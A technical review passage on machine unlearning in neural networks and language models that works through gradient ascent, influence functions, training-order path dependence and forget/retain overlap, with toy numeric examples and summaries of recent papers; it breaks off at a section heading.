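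Defeating this attack does not prove that unlearning has reached the retrained model. Thudi and colleagues applied amnesiac unlearning in 27 set-ups and compared the verification error with a score for how confidently an attacker could identify the removed example. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so a lower risk of identification was not associated with a smaller distance from the retrained weights.

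Subtracting a batch's update also removes what the model learned from every other example in that batch. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to the original when they removed up to 1% of the batches and fell quickly beyond that, though a little further training restored it. Even a small forget set can exceed that limit. With 64 examples per batch, a random 1% of the examples would appear in about 47% of the batches in each pass. The method therefore suits removing single records, and even then the developer has to store an update as large as the model for every batch it might later need to subtract.

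### Storing a correction for each example

What amnesiac unlearning leaves behind is the effect of an example on later updates. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, estimate that effect by following the gap between two imaginary runs, one with the example and one without it. The runs start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order. Let d be the weights of the run without the example minus those of the run with it. At each step, d changes approximately as follows:

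- If the batch does not contain the example, d becomes (I − ηH)d, where H is the Hessian of that batch and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is.
- If the batch does contain it, d becomes (I − ηH)d + (η/b)g, where g is the example's gradient at that point in training and b is the batch size.

The extra term (η/b)g adds back the gradient that the example's step subtracted. The factor (I − ηH) then carries the gap forward through the later steps, which shrink it in directions where the loss curves upwards and widen it where the loss curves downwards. At the end of training, d is the correction for that example, and the developer adds it to the weights when a deletion request arrives. The calculation only needs products of a Hessian and a vector, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient, so the computer never has to build or invert a Hessian.

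For A and then B, with one example per batch, the correction is ηg_A − η²H_B g_A. Adding it cancels both A's direct contribution and its effect on B, which leaves θ₀ − ηg_B. In the one-weight model, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Training on B alone (the target) | 0.0200 |
| Ascent on A | 0.0204 |
| Subtracting A's stored update | 0.0188 |
| Adding the correction for A | 0.0200 |

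Ascent happens to come closer here than subtracting the stored update, even though it uses less information, because its two errors have opposite signs and offset each other. With another pair of examples, the two errors could add up.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that the corrections are additive, meaning that the correction for a set of examples equals the sum of the corrections for each example. This restores something close to the superposition that premise (1) rules out, because the estimated effect of removing examples splits into one share per example even though the weights themselves do not. The theorem applies only to the estimates, which ignore how a larger departure from the original run would change the Hessians, so they should become less accurate as the developer removes more data.

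The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using a logistic regression with 7,850 weights and a small neural network with 21,840 weights. They removed 20% of the training examples one at a time and added noise to the result to obtain a certificate. The neural network classified 91.5% of the test images correctly, 2.25 percentage points below the retrained network. Two methods that use the inverse of the Hessian at the end of training scored 83.5% and 82.75%. Deleting the examples took 0.03 seconds in total, after nine minutes of preparation. The certificate was very weak, with ε = 100 and δ = 0.1.

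Their bound on the error also depends heavily on the shape of the loss. It contains a factor ρ raised to a power that grows with the number of training steps. On a strongly convex loss with a suitable learning rate, ρ is below 1 and the bound becomes tiny. Qiao and colleagues say the bound extends to most non-convex losses. But if the loss curves downwards in any direction, as it often does in neural networks, their definition makes ρ larger than 1, and the bound grows with every step.

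The greater obstacle for language models is storage. For each training example, the method stores a vector with one entry per model weight, and computing these vectors requires the intermediate weights from the whole training run. For a model with a billion weights trained on a million books, treating each book as one example, the vectors alone would take up about 4 petabytes.

### The influence-function step

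If training has reached a minimum of the loss, a developer can estimate the weights that retraining without the example would produce, even with no record of the original training run. The technique comes from robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning to find which training examples were responsible for a prediction.

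Suppose the weights minimise the average loss over n examples, and let H be the Hessian of that average. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Taking out one example, with gradient g, leaves a gradient of −g/n from the others, so the weights are no longer at a minimum. Moving them by Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ. The new minimum is where the two cancel, HΔ = g/n, and therefore

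Δ = (1/n) H⁻¹ g

An ascent step moves the weights by ηg. The two formulas would be the same if H⁻¹ were nη times the identity matrix, so ascent treats the loss as equally curved in every direction.

Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal. Retraining without one example moves the weights very little where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place. The weights can move a long way where the loss is nearly flat, because that one example may have been the main thing fixing them.

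For example, take a model with two weights, n = 100, g = (1, 1), and curvatures of 10 and 0.1 in the two directions. The correct step is

(1/100) × (1/10, 1/0.1) = (0.001, 0.1)

Ascent moves both weights by the same amount. With η = 0.1, the second weight moves the right distance, but the first moves a hundred times too far. With η = 0.001, the first moves the right distance, but the second moves only 1% as far as it should.

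Overshooting is much more harmful than undershooting because it happens in the direction that most affects the loss on the other examples. If the loss on the retained data has these same curvatures, it starts 0.0005 above its minimum in the original model. After ascent with η = 0.1, it is 0.049 above, about 97 times as much. The best ascent step, with η of about 0.002, removes only 4% of the original excess. No learning rate fixes this, because the correct step points in a different direction from g.

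Nearly all the information in H comes from the other training examples, so a local method has no access to it. One of Koh and Liang's methods for computing H⁻¹g adds this information gradually. It scales the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1, starts with v = g, and repeatedly replaces v with g + (I − H)v, estimating H from randomly chosen training examples. The starting value points in the direction of an ascent step, and each repetition corrects it using the rest of the data. In the two-weight example, the first coordinate is correct from the start, but the second begins at 1% of its correct value and reaches only about 63% after a hundred repetitions.

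The step assumes that the removed data is a small part of the training set. In the model trained on the numbers 1 and 3, deleting the 3 removes half the data, and the formula gives 1.5, whereas retraining would give 1. Qiao and colleagues describe a variant, the Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the retained data only and divides by the number of retained examples. It gives 1 here, and it matches retraining exactly for any quadratic loss.

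### Why influence functions struggle in deep networks

The derivation requires the weights to be at an exact minimum and the loss to curve upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang first tested it on a logistic regression model, which meets both conditions. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image, removed each in turn and retrained the model. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

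Deep networks meet neither condition. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that their losses often have flat or downward-curving directions and that developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. A completely flat direction makes H impossible to invert, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports many such directions in overparameterised networks.

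The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every curvature before inverting. In a flat direction, the size of the step then depends on λ instead of the curvature. With n = 100 and a gradient of 1, the weight moves by 1 if λ is 0.01 and by 0.1 if λ is 0.1, and the data provide no basis for choosing between these values of λ. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, the step becomes g/(nλ), which is plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1/(nλ).

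Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that influence functions in neural networks approximate the result of raising the loss on the example while keeping the model's predictions and weights close to what they were, rather than the result of retraining without the example. On this account, the influence step in a deep network is a form of ascent that limits how much the model changes.

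The formula also starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from scratch. In a non-convex model, the starting weights can affect the outcome more than the removed data do, according to *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Koh and Liang's test on a neural network avoided this problem because they continued training from the original weights after removing each image. However, *IMU* (2025), a paper on influence-based unlearning, cites a later, broad empirical study that found that influence estimates for deep networks are often brittle and unreliable.

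The estimates still have some use. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether influence functions identified those sentences as the source of what the model had learned. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. One of the three versions of influence functions they tested sets H to the identity matrix, the same simplification that ascent makes. Finding the responsible examples is easier than removing their effect, because a ranking can be roughly right even if every estimated step is the wrong size.

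### The order of the examples during ascent

The order of ascent steps also matters. Taking an ascent step on one forgotten example, C, and then on another, D, gives a different result from taking them in the opposite order. The difference is η²(H_D g_C − H_C g_D), the same as for two training steps, because reversing the sign of both updates leaves their product unchanged.

Suppose the one-weight model is at w = 2 and has to forget the numbers 3 and 5, with a learning rate of 0.1. Ascent on the 3 and then the 5 moves w to 1.8 and then 1.16. In the other order, w moves to 1.4 and then 1.08. The second order moves w further because the 5 has the larger gradient, so ascending on it first adds more to the gradient of the remaining example.

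Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, found this kind of effect in real networks. With the same forget set and number of updates, changing the order markedly changed the balance between forgetting and accuracy on the retain set. They attribute this to ascent updates not commuting, which means that swapping two of them changes the result. To reduce early drift in the weights, they start with the examples on which the model is most certain and leave the uncertain ones until last. On image and text classification, this order made the models forget the chosen examples effectively and preserved more accuracy on the retain set than a random order did. The method remains local because it needs no retained data.

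A related workshop paper, *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026), compared different orders of the forget-set examples on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset. Sorting the examples consistently pushed the outcome towards one extreme or the other, while results from random orders varied widely. This held whether the researchers sorted by model uncertainty, loss or gradient size. A single run of ascent in random order is therefore weak evidence of how well ascent works on a given forget set.

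The best order is less clear. *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (2024) applied ascent to whole classes of data, from the hardest to forget to the easiest. On four datasets, this did significantly better than the reverse order or removing everything at once. The paper ranked the data by privacy risk rather than uncertainty, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they don't establish a general rule either.

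A good order reduces the damage from ascent, but it does not supply the missing H⁻¹. It also cannot change the order in which the model originally learned its data. Yu and colleagues found that this original order also affects where ascent leads in language models trained in stages.

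## How the order of training stages changes what ascent does

Premise (2) is that training is path-dependent. Swapping two training steps changes the weights only slightly, but developers train language models in large stages, first on general text, then on examples of following instructions, then perhaps on specialised material. Yu and colleagues applied the same unlearning method to models that had gone through the same stages in different orders. They proved that in a simple model ascent makes two such models diverge, and they found a similar effect in language models. They concluded that a local method that ignores a model's history cannot reliably match the retrained model.

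### Two stages of linear regression

The proof concerns linear regression, where the prediction for an input is a weighted sum of its entries. Each dataset consists of a matrix X, with one row per example, and a list y of correct answers, so the predictions are Xθ. Training starts at θ = 0. A stage chooses the θ that minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where θ_prev is the result of the stage before. The second term keeps the new weights near the old ones, much as a short round of fine-tuning does, and μ sets how strongly. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A. Yu and colleagues prove that if the data come from continuous distributions, the two end up with different weights with probability 1.

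In the one-weight model with μ = 1, a training stage on a single number moves w halfway to that number. Training on the 3 and then the 1 takes w to 1.5 and then to 1.25. The opposite order takes w to 0.5 and then to 1.75.

Shankar and colleagues attribute the failure of ascent to training that is both "highly non-convex and path-dependent", but training can be path-dependent without being non-convex. Every stage here has a loss with a single minimum, and the order still matters because each stage moves the weights towards fitting its own data and partly undoes the stage before.

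### Why ascent widens the gap

Suppose the forget set has k examples, with inputs X_F and answers y_F. An ascent step on the average squared error is

θ ← θ + (2η/k) X_Fᵀ(X_F θ − y_F)

Both models take the same kind of step on the same data. Subtracting one update from the other cancels y_F, so the difference Δ between their weights after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) X_Fᵀ X_F

The matrix M stretches the directions that the forget inputs span and sends all others to zero. Each step therefore widens the gap between the models by a fixed percentage along the spanned directions and leaves it unchanged along the others. At 2% per step, the gap along a spanned direction is about seven times as large after 100 steps. The distance that defines retrain equivalence uses squared differences, so it grows by a factor of about 52.

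In the one-weight model, forgetting the 3 should leave the same value of w for both orders, because only the stage on the 1 remains. That stage alone takes w from 0 to 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, each ascent step increases the distance between w and 3 by 2%.

| Ascent steps | Model that learned the 3 first | Model that learned the 3 last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
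| 18 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| 35 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | −9.68 | −6.06 | 3.62 |

Both models pass through the target, one after 18 steps and the other after 35. A developer who doesn't know the order of the training stages can't tell from the learning rate and the forget set when to stop. After the same number of steps, the two models are always at least 0.5 apart, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more from the target.

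The theorem extends this to many weights and a set of m test inputs. After some number of steps t₀, the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

(σ² ‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) (1 + ρ)^(2t)

Here PΔ₀ is the part of the initial gap that lies in the span of the forget inputs, and ρ is its average growth rate. σ is the smallest effect that a unit change within that span can have on the test predictions. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, their predictions could differ by at most 4ε, so once the bound exceeds 4ε, at most one of them can be retrain equivalent.

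The bound applies only after a minimum number of steps because the fixed part of the gap between two models' predictions can at first cancel the growing part. Two models can therefore make the same predictions before unlearning and diverge during it. For example, suppose two models differ by +0.5 in one weight and −0.5 in another, and ascent on the forget set increases only the first difference, by 2% per step. For the input (1, 1), their predictions are identical at the start and 3.1 apart after 100 steps.

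### How much the theorem proves

Ascent on a squared loss never converges, so a long run takes even a single model far from its target, whether or not its full training history is known. Comparing two training orders therefore adds little for long runs, and for short runs the bound may not apply yet. Yu and colleagues turned to experiments partly because, as they acknowledge, practitioners avoid long runs, which make the model collapse.

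The fixed part of the gap supports a simpler argument, which holds however many steps each model takes. Suppose ascent on the forget set can change only the first of two weights, and two models that should match the same retrained model differ by 0.3 in the second. Ascent can't reduce that difference, so at least one model's second weight stays 0.15 or more away from the retrained model's. The same holds for every method that only follows gradients on the forget set, because in a linear model all such gradients are combinations of the forget inputs.

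The theorem shows that ascent magnifies differences between models, whether they come from the order of training stages or from something else. The models don't need to have trained on the forget set. In the appendix, the forget set can be any set whose inputs come from a continuous distribution. The proof fixes the forget inputs and then draws the training inputs at random, but with small changes it also covers forget sets taken from the training data. If neither model had trained on the forget set, each would already be the model that retraining without it would produce, and the right number of ascent steps would be zero.

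A more serious difficulty is that the conclusion about retrain equivalence depends on comparing both orders with the same retrained model, when each order may have its own. Suppose training begins with a 5, which the developer later has to forget, and continues with the 3 and the 1 in either order. The finished weight is 1.875 if the 3 comes before the 1, and 2.375 if it comes after. Retraining without the 5, in the same order, gives 1.25 and 1.75. Ten ascent steps on the 5 take the two models to 1.19 and 1.80. The gap between them has grown from 0.5 to 0.61, yet each is within 0.06 of its own retrained model. Divergence between two orders is therefore evidence against retrain equivalence only if both orders have the same retrained model.

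### Moving one stage in a language model's training

The main experiment by Yu and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They fine-tuned five published models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families. Fine-tuning had four stages:

- 4,000 examples of following instructions
- 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, from a dataset called TOFU
- 8,000 school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K, with worked solutions
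- 4,500 examples of a particular style of response, which served as the forget set

The forget stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages always kept the same order. This gave 20 fine-tuned models. Each stage began with a fresh optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so the four versions of each model share the same retrained model once the forget stage is left out, apart from the randomness of training.

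The researchers applied three local methods to each of the 20 models. One was plain ascent. Another was negative preference optimization (NPO), a bounded variant whose push weakens as the forgotten answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The third was SimNPO, a version of NPO that does without the comparison to the original model. They measured forgetting by the average drop in the log probability of the trained response and 20 rewordings of it. After one pass of ascent through the forget set, the drops were:

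| Model | Forget stage first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

A drop of 7.89 divides the probability by about 2,700, and a drop of 0.18 by only 1.2. In the last position, the responses became more likely on average in the largest Qwen model. The two largest models have smaller scores partly because the researchers unlearned them at half the learning rate, so the rows are not comparable.

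The bounded methods reduced the differences but did not remove them. On the 8B Llama model, NPO gave drops of 2.18, 2.21, 3.45 and 0.68 for the four positions, and SimNPO gave 1.79, 1.65, 1.73 and 0.67.

Side effects also varied. According to Yu and colleagues, the loss of accuracy on GSM8K after unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Their figures for ascent on the two largest models are:

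| Change in GSM8K accuracy (points) | Forget stage first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | +12.1 | +19.3 | +18.7 | +36.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | +5.9 | −7.5 | −22.5 | +0.7 |

The spread is 24 points for the Llama model and 28 for the Qwen model. The word "loss" fits the Llama figures poorly. The paper's table marks higher scores as better, which would mean that unlearning improved this model's mathematics in all four cases, by very different amounts.

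Training and unlearning took a lot of compute, so most of these results come from one run each. For the 1.5B Qwen model, the researchers repeated the experiment with four random seeds and measured the log probability of the trained response. The uncertainty for each position was small over the first few steps and grew steadily afterwards.

### The recency effect

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the forget stage came last. Yu and colleagues call this the *recency effect* and report one exception, the 1.5B Qwen model with SimNPO. Their table contains a second, the 14B Qwen model with SimNPO, where the drop was 0.99 with the forget stage last and 0.24 with it first. The other three positions follow no consistent order. With plain ascent, forgetting was fastest with the forget stage first in two models, second in one and third in two.

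The one-weight model also has a recency effect. The model that learned the 3 last takes almost twice as many steps to reach the target, because it starts nearer to 3, where the gradient is smaller, and has further to go. Something similar may happen in language models, because a model tends to have its lowest loss on what it has just learned. *LoReUn* (2025), a paper on weighting examples by their loss, reports that the examples that remained after unlearning had lower initial losses on average than those the model forgot.

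Yu and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. In the 1B and 8B Llama models, versions that started with nearly identical predictions on both the forgotten and the retained prompts still diverged during unlearning. The linear model allows for this because different weights can produce the same predictions.

They also suggest that the learning rate plays a part, because it falls towards the end of training, which could make the model fit the last stage especially closely. But in their experiment the learning rate restarted and fell again in every stage, so the forget stage had the same schedule wherever it came in the order. A simpler explanation is that no later training had disturbed what the model learned in the last stage.

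Slower forgetting often came with less damage. With plain ascent on the 8B Llama model, the average log probability of the TOFU answers shifted by 0.67 when the forget stage came last, and by between 1.15 and 3.07 when it came earlier. But at a learning rate five times higher, the 1.5B Qwen model forgot most slowly, and was damaged most, when the forget stage came last.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, argues that facts from pretraining are harder to remove than facts added by fine-tuning. Facts added by fine-tuning tend to be isolated, so further fine-tuning can undo them fairly directly, whereas facts from pretraining may be entangled with much else that the model knows. This is compatible with the recency effect, even though pretraining comes before fine-tuning, because Yu and colleagues moved the same examples around within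 fine-tuning and did not compare them with anything learned in pretraining.

### The missing comparison with a retrained model

All four versions of each model have the same target, a retrained model, but the researchers never trained one. They think the rapid divergence between models trained on the same data is enough to show that the goal is badly posed, and they say they were not trying to find which order ends closest to the retrained model.

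The published scores do not quite establish that. They measure how far each model moved from its starting point, and models that start in different places must move by different amounts to reach the same target. In the one-weight example, w has to fall by 0.75 under one training order and by 1.25 under the other. Retrain equivalence could therefore require unequal scores.

The recency effect is hard to explain in this way. A model that has just learned a response probably gives it the highest probability and so needs the largest drop, but its probability fell the least. The Llama models that started with nearly identical predictions are better evidence. If their predictions on the same prompts differ substantially after the same number of steps, they cannot all match the retrained model.

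One of these models could still match the retrained model, and the others might come close after a different number of steps. The experiment shows that no single recipe works for every training history, but it doesn't show how close ascent can get to the retrained model when someone tunes it for one history.

A developer might try to tune gradient ascent by stopping each model when its loss on the forget set reaches the level expected of a retrained model. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) tested this kind of matching in *Loss is Not Behavior*. They used several gradient-based methods to make small networks forget one class of handwritten digits, and matched the loss on the forget set to that of a retrained network. The methods still produced very different outputs, and all of them could differ substantially from the retrained network. This can happen because the loss is an average,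 and many different sets of predictions can have the same average.

### Whether other wordings go too

A smaller experiment by Yu and colleagues tested how far forgetting spreads. It used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 40 prompts, each with three responses: a target wording, a second wording with the same meaning, and a response with a different meaning. The model learned the three sets of responses in one of the six possible orders. Then the researchers ran ascent on the target wording alone for 20 passes through the data.

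Forgetting is *superficial* here if only the target wording becomes unlikely, and *deep* if the second wording does too. These terms describe the model's outputs, so even deep forgetting may suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The outcomes began to differ after five passes, and the difference was clear by the tenth.

| Order of the other two sets | Target learned first | Target learned second | Target learned last |
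|---|---|---|---|
| Second wording, then different response | Deep | Superficial | Superficial |
| Different response, then second wording | Deep | Superficial | Superficial |

The models in each row share a retrained model and differ only in the target's position in the training order. Forgetting was deep only when the model had learned the target first. The experiment covered one model, 40 prompts and six orders, so it shows that order can matter but is weak evidence for a general rule about the effect of each order.

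Deep forgetting also fails the standard of retrain equivalence. The second wording was not in the forget set, so a model retrained without the target would have learned it and should still produce it. A developer would prefer deep forgetting only if the goal were to eliminate a kind of answer rather than to match the retrained model.

### Three aims in conflict

Yu and colleagues sum up their results as an "impossibility triangle". When a model has been through several stages of training, an unlearning method can have at most two of these properties:

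- It is local, using only gradients on the forget set.
- It works without knowledge of the training history.
- It achieves retrain equivalence.

A local method with no knowledge of the training history cannot be guaranteed to match the retrained model, though it may do so in a particular case, as ascent does after 18 steps in the one-weight example. The evidence for the general claim is a theorem about linear models and experiments that suggest language models behave similarly.

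Giving up one property also doesn't ensure the other two. A developer who knew the order of the stages would know when to stop ascent in the one-weight model, but in a larger model ascent still couldn't change weights that the forget set doesn't affect. The training history is more useful when it includes saved weights. If the forget stage came last, the checkpoint from just before it is the model that retraining without the forget set would produce.

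An unlearning method that isn't local uses retained data, and Yu and colleagues object that the amount required tends to grow with the complexity of what the model has learned. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) develops certified unlearning for models that learn one task after another. Its method uses past data and a record of earlier deletions, so it is not local and relies on the model's history. A record of deletions can matter because changes made after training are also part of that history. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) starts from one fixed model and studies the order in which a developer carries out several deletion requests.

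The remaining choice is to give up retrain equivalence and judge unlearning by its practical effects. Whatever the standard, Yu and colleagues consider it unfair to compare unlearning methods without accounting for the training path, since it affects methods differently.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* without relying on training stages or step counts. They study methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Yu and colleagues start from different models with a common target, whereas Radić and colleagues look for datasets that produce the same model but have different targets.

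For example, the one-weight model outputs the average of its data when trained to the minimum of its loss. That average is 2 both for the numbers 1 and 3 and for the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Without the 3, the right answer is 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Any method given only the weight 2 and the number 3 has to treat both cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong, however many steps it takes and whatever loss it uses.

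Storing the number of training examples would solve this case, but it is often not enough. Radić and colleagues consider a classifier that stores only the smallest number with a positive label. Two datasets of the same size can share that number but have different boundaries after the developer deletes it, because the new boundary is the next smallest number with a positive label, which can be anywhere above the first. They prove that deleting one example can leave two targets arbitrarily far apart for the support vector machine, a standard classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. No forget-only method can therefore give a finite guarantee that covers all datasets, unless it makes the model useless.

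The proof covers randomized unlearning methods. If N datasets lead to the same trained model, an unlearning method produces the same distribution of outputs for all of them. When the N targets are far apart, that distribution must split its probability among them, so at least one target gets no more than 1/N of it.

The remedy is for the model to store more about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more in several cases. One case is the classifier that stores the smallest positive number, trained on 1,000 examples from a line with 1,024,000 possible positions. In the type of dataset they analyse, the stored number carries 10 bits of information about the data. To handle any deletion of up to 100 examples almost exactly, the model would need to store about 1,000 bits. For ridge regression, the type of model in Yu and colleagues' theorem, Radić and colleagues construct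 datasets that all produce weights of zero. Those weights carry no information about which dataset the model was trained on, but handling single deletions requires about one bit for every five examples.

These results don't rule out forget-only unlearning in language models, which memorise a good deal of their training data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a method could use that memorised information to work out the retrained model. Ascent doesn't use it this way, since it uses the current weights only to compute gradients on the forget set.

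### How the training text presents the facts

The wording of facts in the training data also affects gradient ascent. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri fine-tuned language models on the same invented facts written in different ways. One dataset had 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 fictitious people. They then tried to remove 100 of the facts with gradient ascent, using wordings that were not in the training data.

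They tracked how much the model still knew of the other facts as its knowledge of the chosen ones declined, and summarised this as the area under a curve. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge disappeared at the same rate, and a score of 1 would mean forgetting without any loss. With one new wording per fact for the ascent, the scores were:

| Presentation of the facts in training | Llama 2, 7B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen3, 4B |
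|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for each fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Three wordings for the facts to forget, one for the others | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One wording for the facts to forget, three for the others | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Passages that mix facts to forget with facts to keep | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Mixed passages, but with each fact in its own sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

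Facts that appeared in three wordings were harder to remove, but they also generally survived better when they were meant to be retained. When every fact had three wordings, the gain in retention outweighed the added difficulty of removal. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads the model to store knowledge in a more structured way. However, the models made the same number of passes through the data in each case, so three wordings also meant three times as many training texts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

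The training texts differ, and so would the retrained models, so this is not strictly path dependence. It still matters because knowing which facts a model learned, and even in what order, isn't enough to predict how well ascent will work. All of these experiments, like those of Yu and colleagues, used knowledge that the models learned in fine-tuning.

Passages that mixed facts to forget with facts to retain had the largest effect. In two of the three models, ascent removed the retained facts at least as fast as the facts it was meant to remove. When the forget set contained all the facts about ten people, and so covered whole passages, the scores rose to between 0.55 and 0.57. Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of mixing to shared wording, which is so extensive within a passage that the model learns its facts together. An update that makes one fact less likely then makes the others in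 the passage less likely too.

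## Overlap between the data to forget and the data to keep

The forget set and the retain set overlap when, for example, passages mix facts to forget with facts to keep. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis et al., NeurIPS 2025) argues that such overlap is a central reason why ascent fails. When the two sets are similar, a model retrained without the forget set still does well on it, because the retained data teaches much the same things. Raising the loss on the forget set then moves the model away from the retrained one. This explanation does not depend on irreversibility or path dependence.

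### Forget sets chosen at random

Suppose the developer picks the forget set at random from the training data. To the retrained model, those examples are like any others that it has never seen, so its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove the bound

P(|Acc_test − Acc_forget| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of examples in the forget set and ε is the size of the gap. For 1,000 examples, a gap of 5 percentage points has a probability of at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%. With 100 examples, the bound for the same gap is above 100% and rules nothing out, though it still limits the probability of a 20-point gap to 0.07%.

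For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels all its training images and 94% of new ones. After retraining without 1,000 random training images, it should mislabel about 60 of them. If gradient ascent instead produced a model that mislabeled 900 of them, that model would get an excellent score for forgetting but would be far from the retrained model.

The bound implies that ascent has to stop early, at a point that depends on how well the model handles new data. It doesn't establish Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning a random set is impossible without degrading the model. Retraining itself unlearns a random set with almost no loss of accuracy, and the first 60 mistakes in the example can bring the model closer to the retrained one. A model could even learn wrong labels for the 1,000 images and still do well on everything else.

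### A case in which every step is wrong

A stronger result concerns logistic regression, a standard model for choosing between two labels. In the simplest version, the model has one weight, w, and every example is either the number 1 with the label 1 or the number −1 with the label −1. The model multiplies the number by w and predicts the sign of the result, so any positive w classifies every example correctly, and a larger w makes the model more confident. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues replace the usual logistic loss with the simpler e^(−w), which is the same for every example, and add a ridge penalty of (λ/2)w² to keep w from growing forever.

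With λ = 0.1, the minimum is where e^(−w) = 0.1w, at a w of about 1.75. Taking out some of the examples doesn't change the average loss, so the retrained weight is also about 1.75. Descent-ascent instead minimises

average retained loss − average forget loss + (λ/2)w²

The two averages are equal and cancel, which leaves only the penalty. Its minimum is at w = 0, where a logistic model gives each label a probability of 50%. At w = 1.75, it would give the right label a probability of 85%.

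With a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks w by 1%, so w is down to 0.64 after 100 steps. Every step moves w further from the retrained model's weight, so it is best to take none. Giving ascent half the weight of descent raises the end point only to 1.33. If ascent has about 4% more weight than descent, there is no minimum and w falls without limit. A smaller penalty widens the gap between the end point and the retrained weight. At λ = 0.001, the original and retrained weights are both 5.25, but descent-ascent still leads to 0.

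The training loss here is convex and has one minimum, so training to that minimum gives the same w regardless of the order of the examples. Ascent fails even though there is no path dependence, because it changes the objective to one with a different solution.

The overlap is total, however. Every forgotten example has an exact equivalent in the retain set, so the original model is already the right answer. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse a model with many weights, in which groups of examples depend on separate weights. In the simplest case, where each example uses a single weight, the minimum for that weight is W(s/λ). Here W is the Lambert function, which solves W(z)e^(W(z)) = z, and s depends on the method:

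- For the original model, s is the share of all training examples that use the weight.
- For the retrained model, s is the share of retained examples that use it.
- For descent-ascent, s is the share of retained examples that use it minus the share of forget examples that do.

Suppose there are 900 retained examples, of which 100 use a particular weight, and 100 examples to forget. With λ = 0.1, the weight ends up as follows:

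| Forget examples that use the weight | Original | Retrained | Descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.407 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.853 | 0.606 | No minimum |

When 5 forget examples use the weight, removing the forget set raises the share of examples that use it from 10.5% to 11.1%. Retraining therefore gives a slightly higher weight than the original, while descent-ascent lowers it. When all 100 forget examples use the weight, retraining gives a lower value, 0.606. Descent-ascent also lowers the weight but continues past 0.606, so stopping at the right moment would give the correct value.

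Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say that descent-ascent does harm immediately, whatever the stopping time. Their proof supports this only when the forget set uses a given model weight about as much as the retain set does, or somewhat less. In this example, that means between 2 and 11 of the 100 forget examples use it. By analogy, the names of a detective novel's characters may appear in no other book, so ascent on them may start in the right direction. But the novel's grammar appears in every other book, and the retrained model would know it just as well.

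They also consider partial overlap, where retained examples have the form (1, ε) and forget examples the form (ε, 1), so that ε measures how similar the two kinds of example are. They find numerically that descent-ascent moves away from the retrained model for a broad range of forget-set sizes. As ε approaches zero, the smallest size that their proof covers grows without limit, so the result doesn't extend to nearly orthogonal data.

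### Getting stuck after ascent

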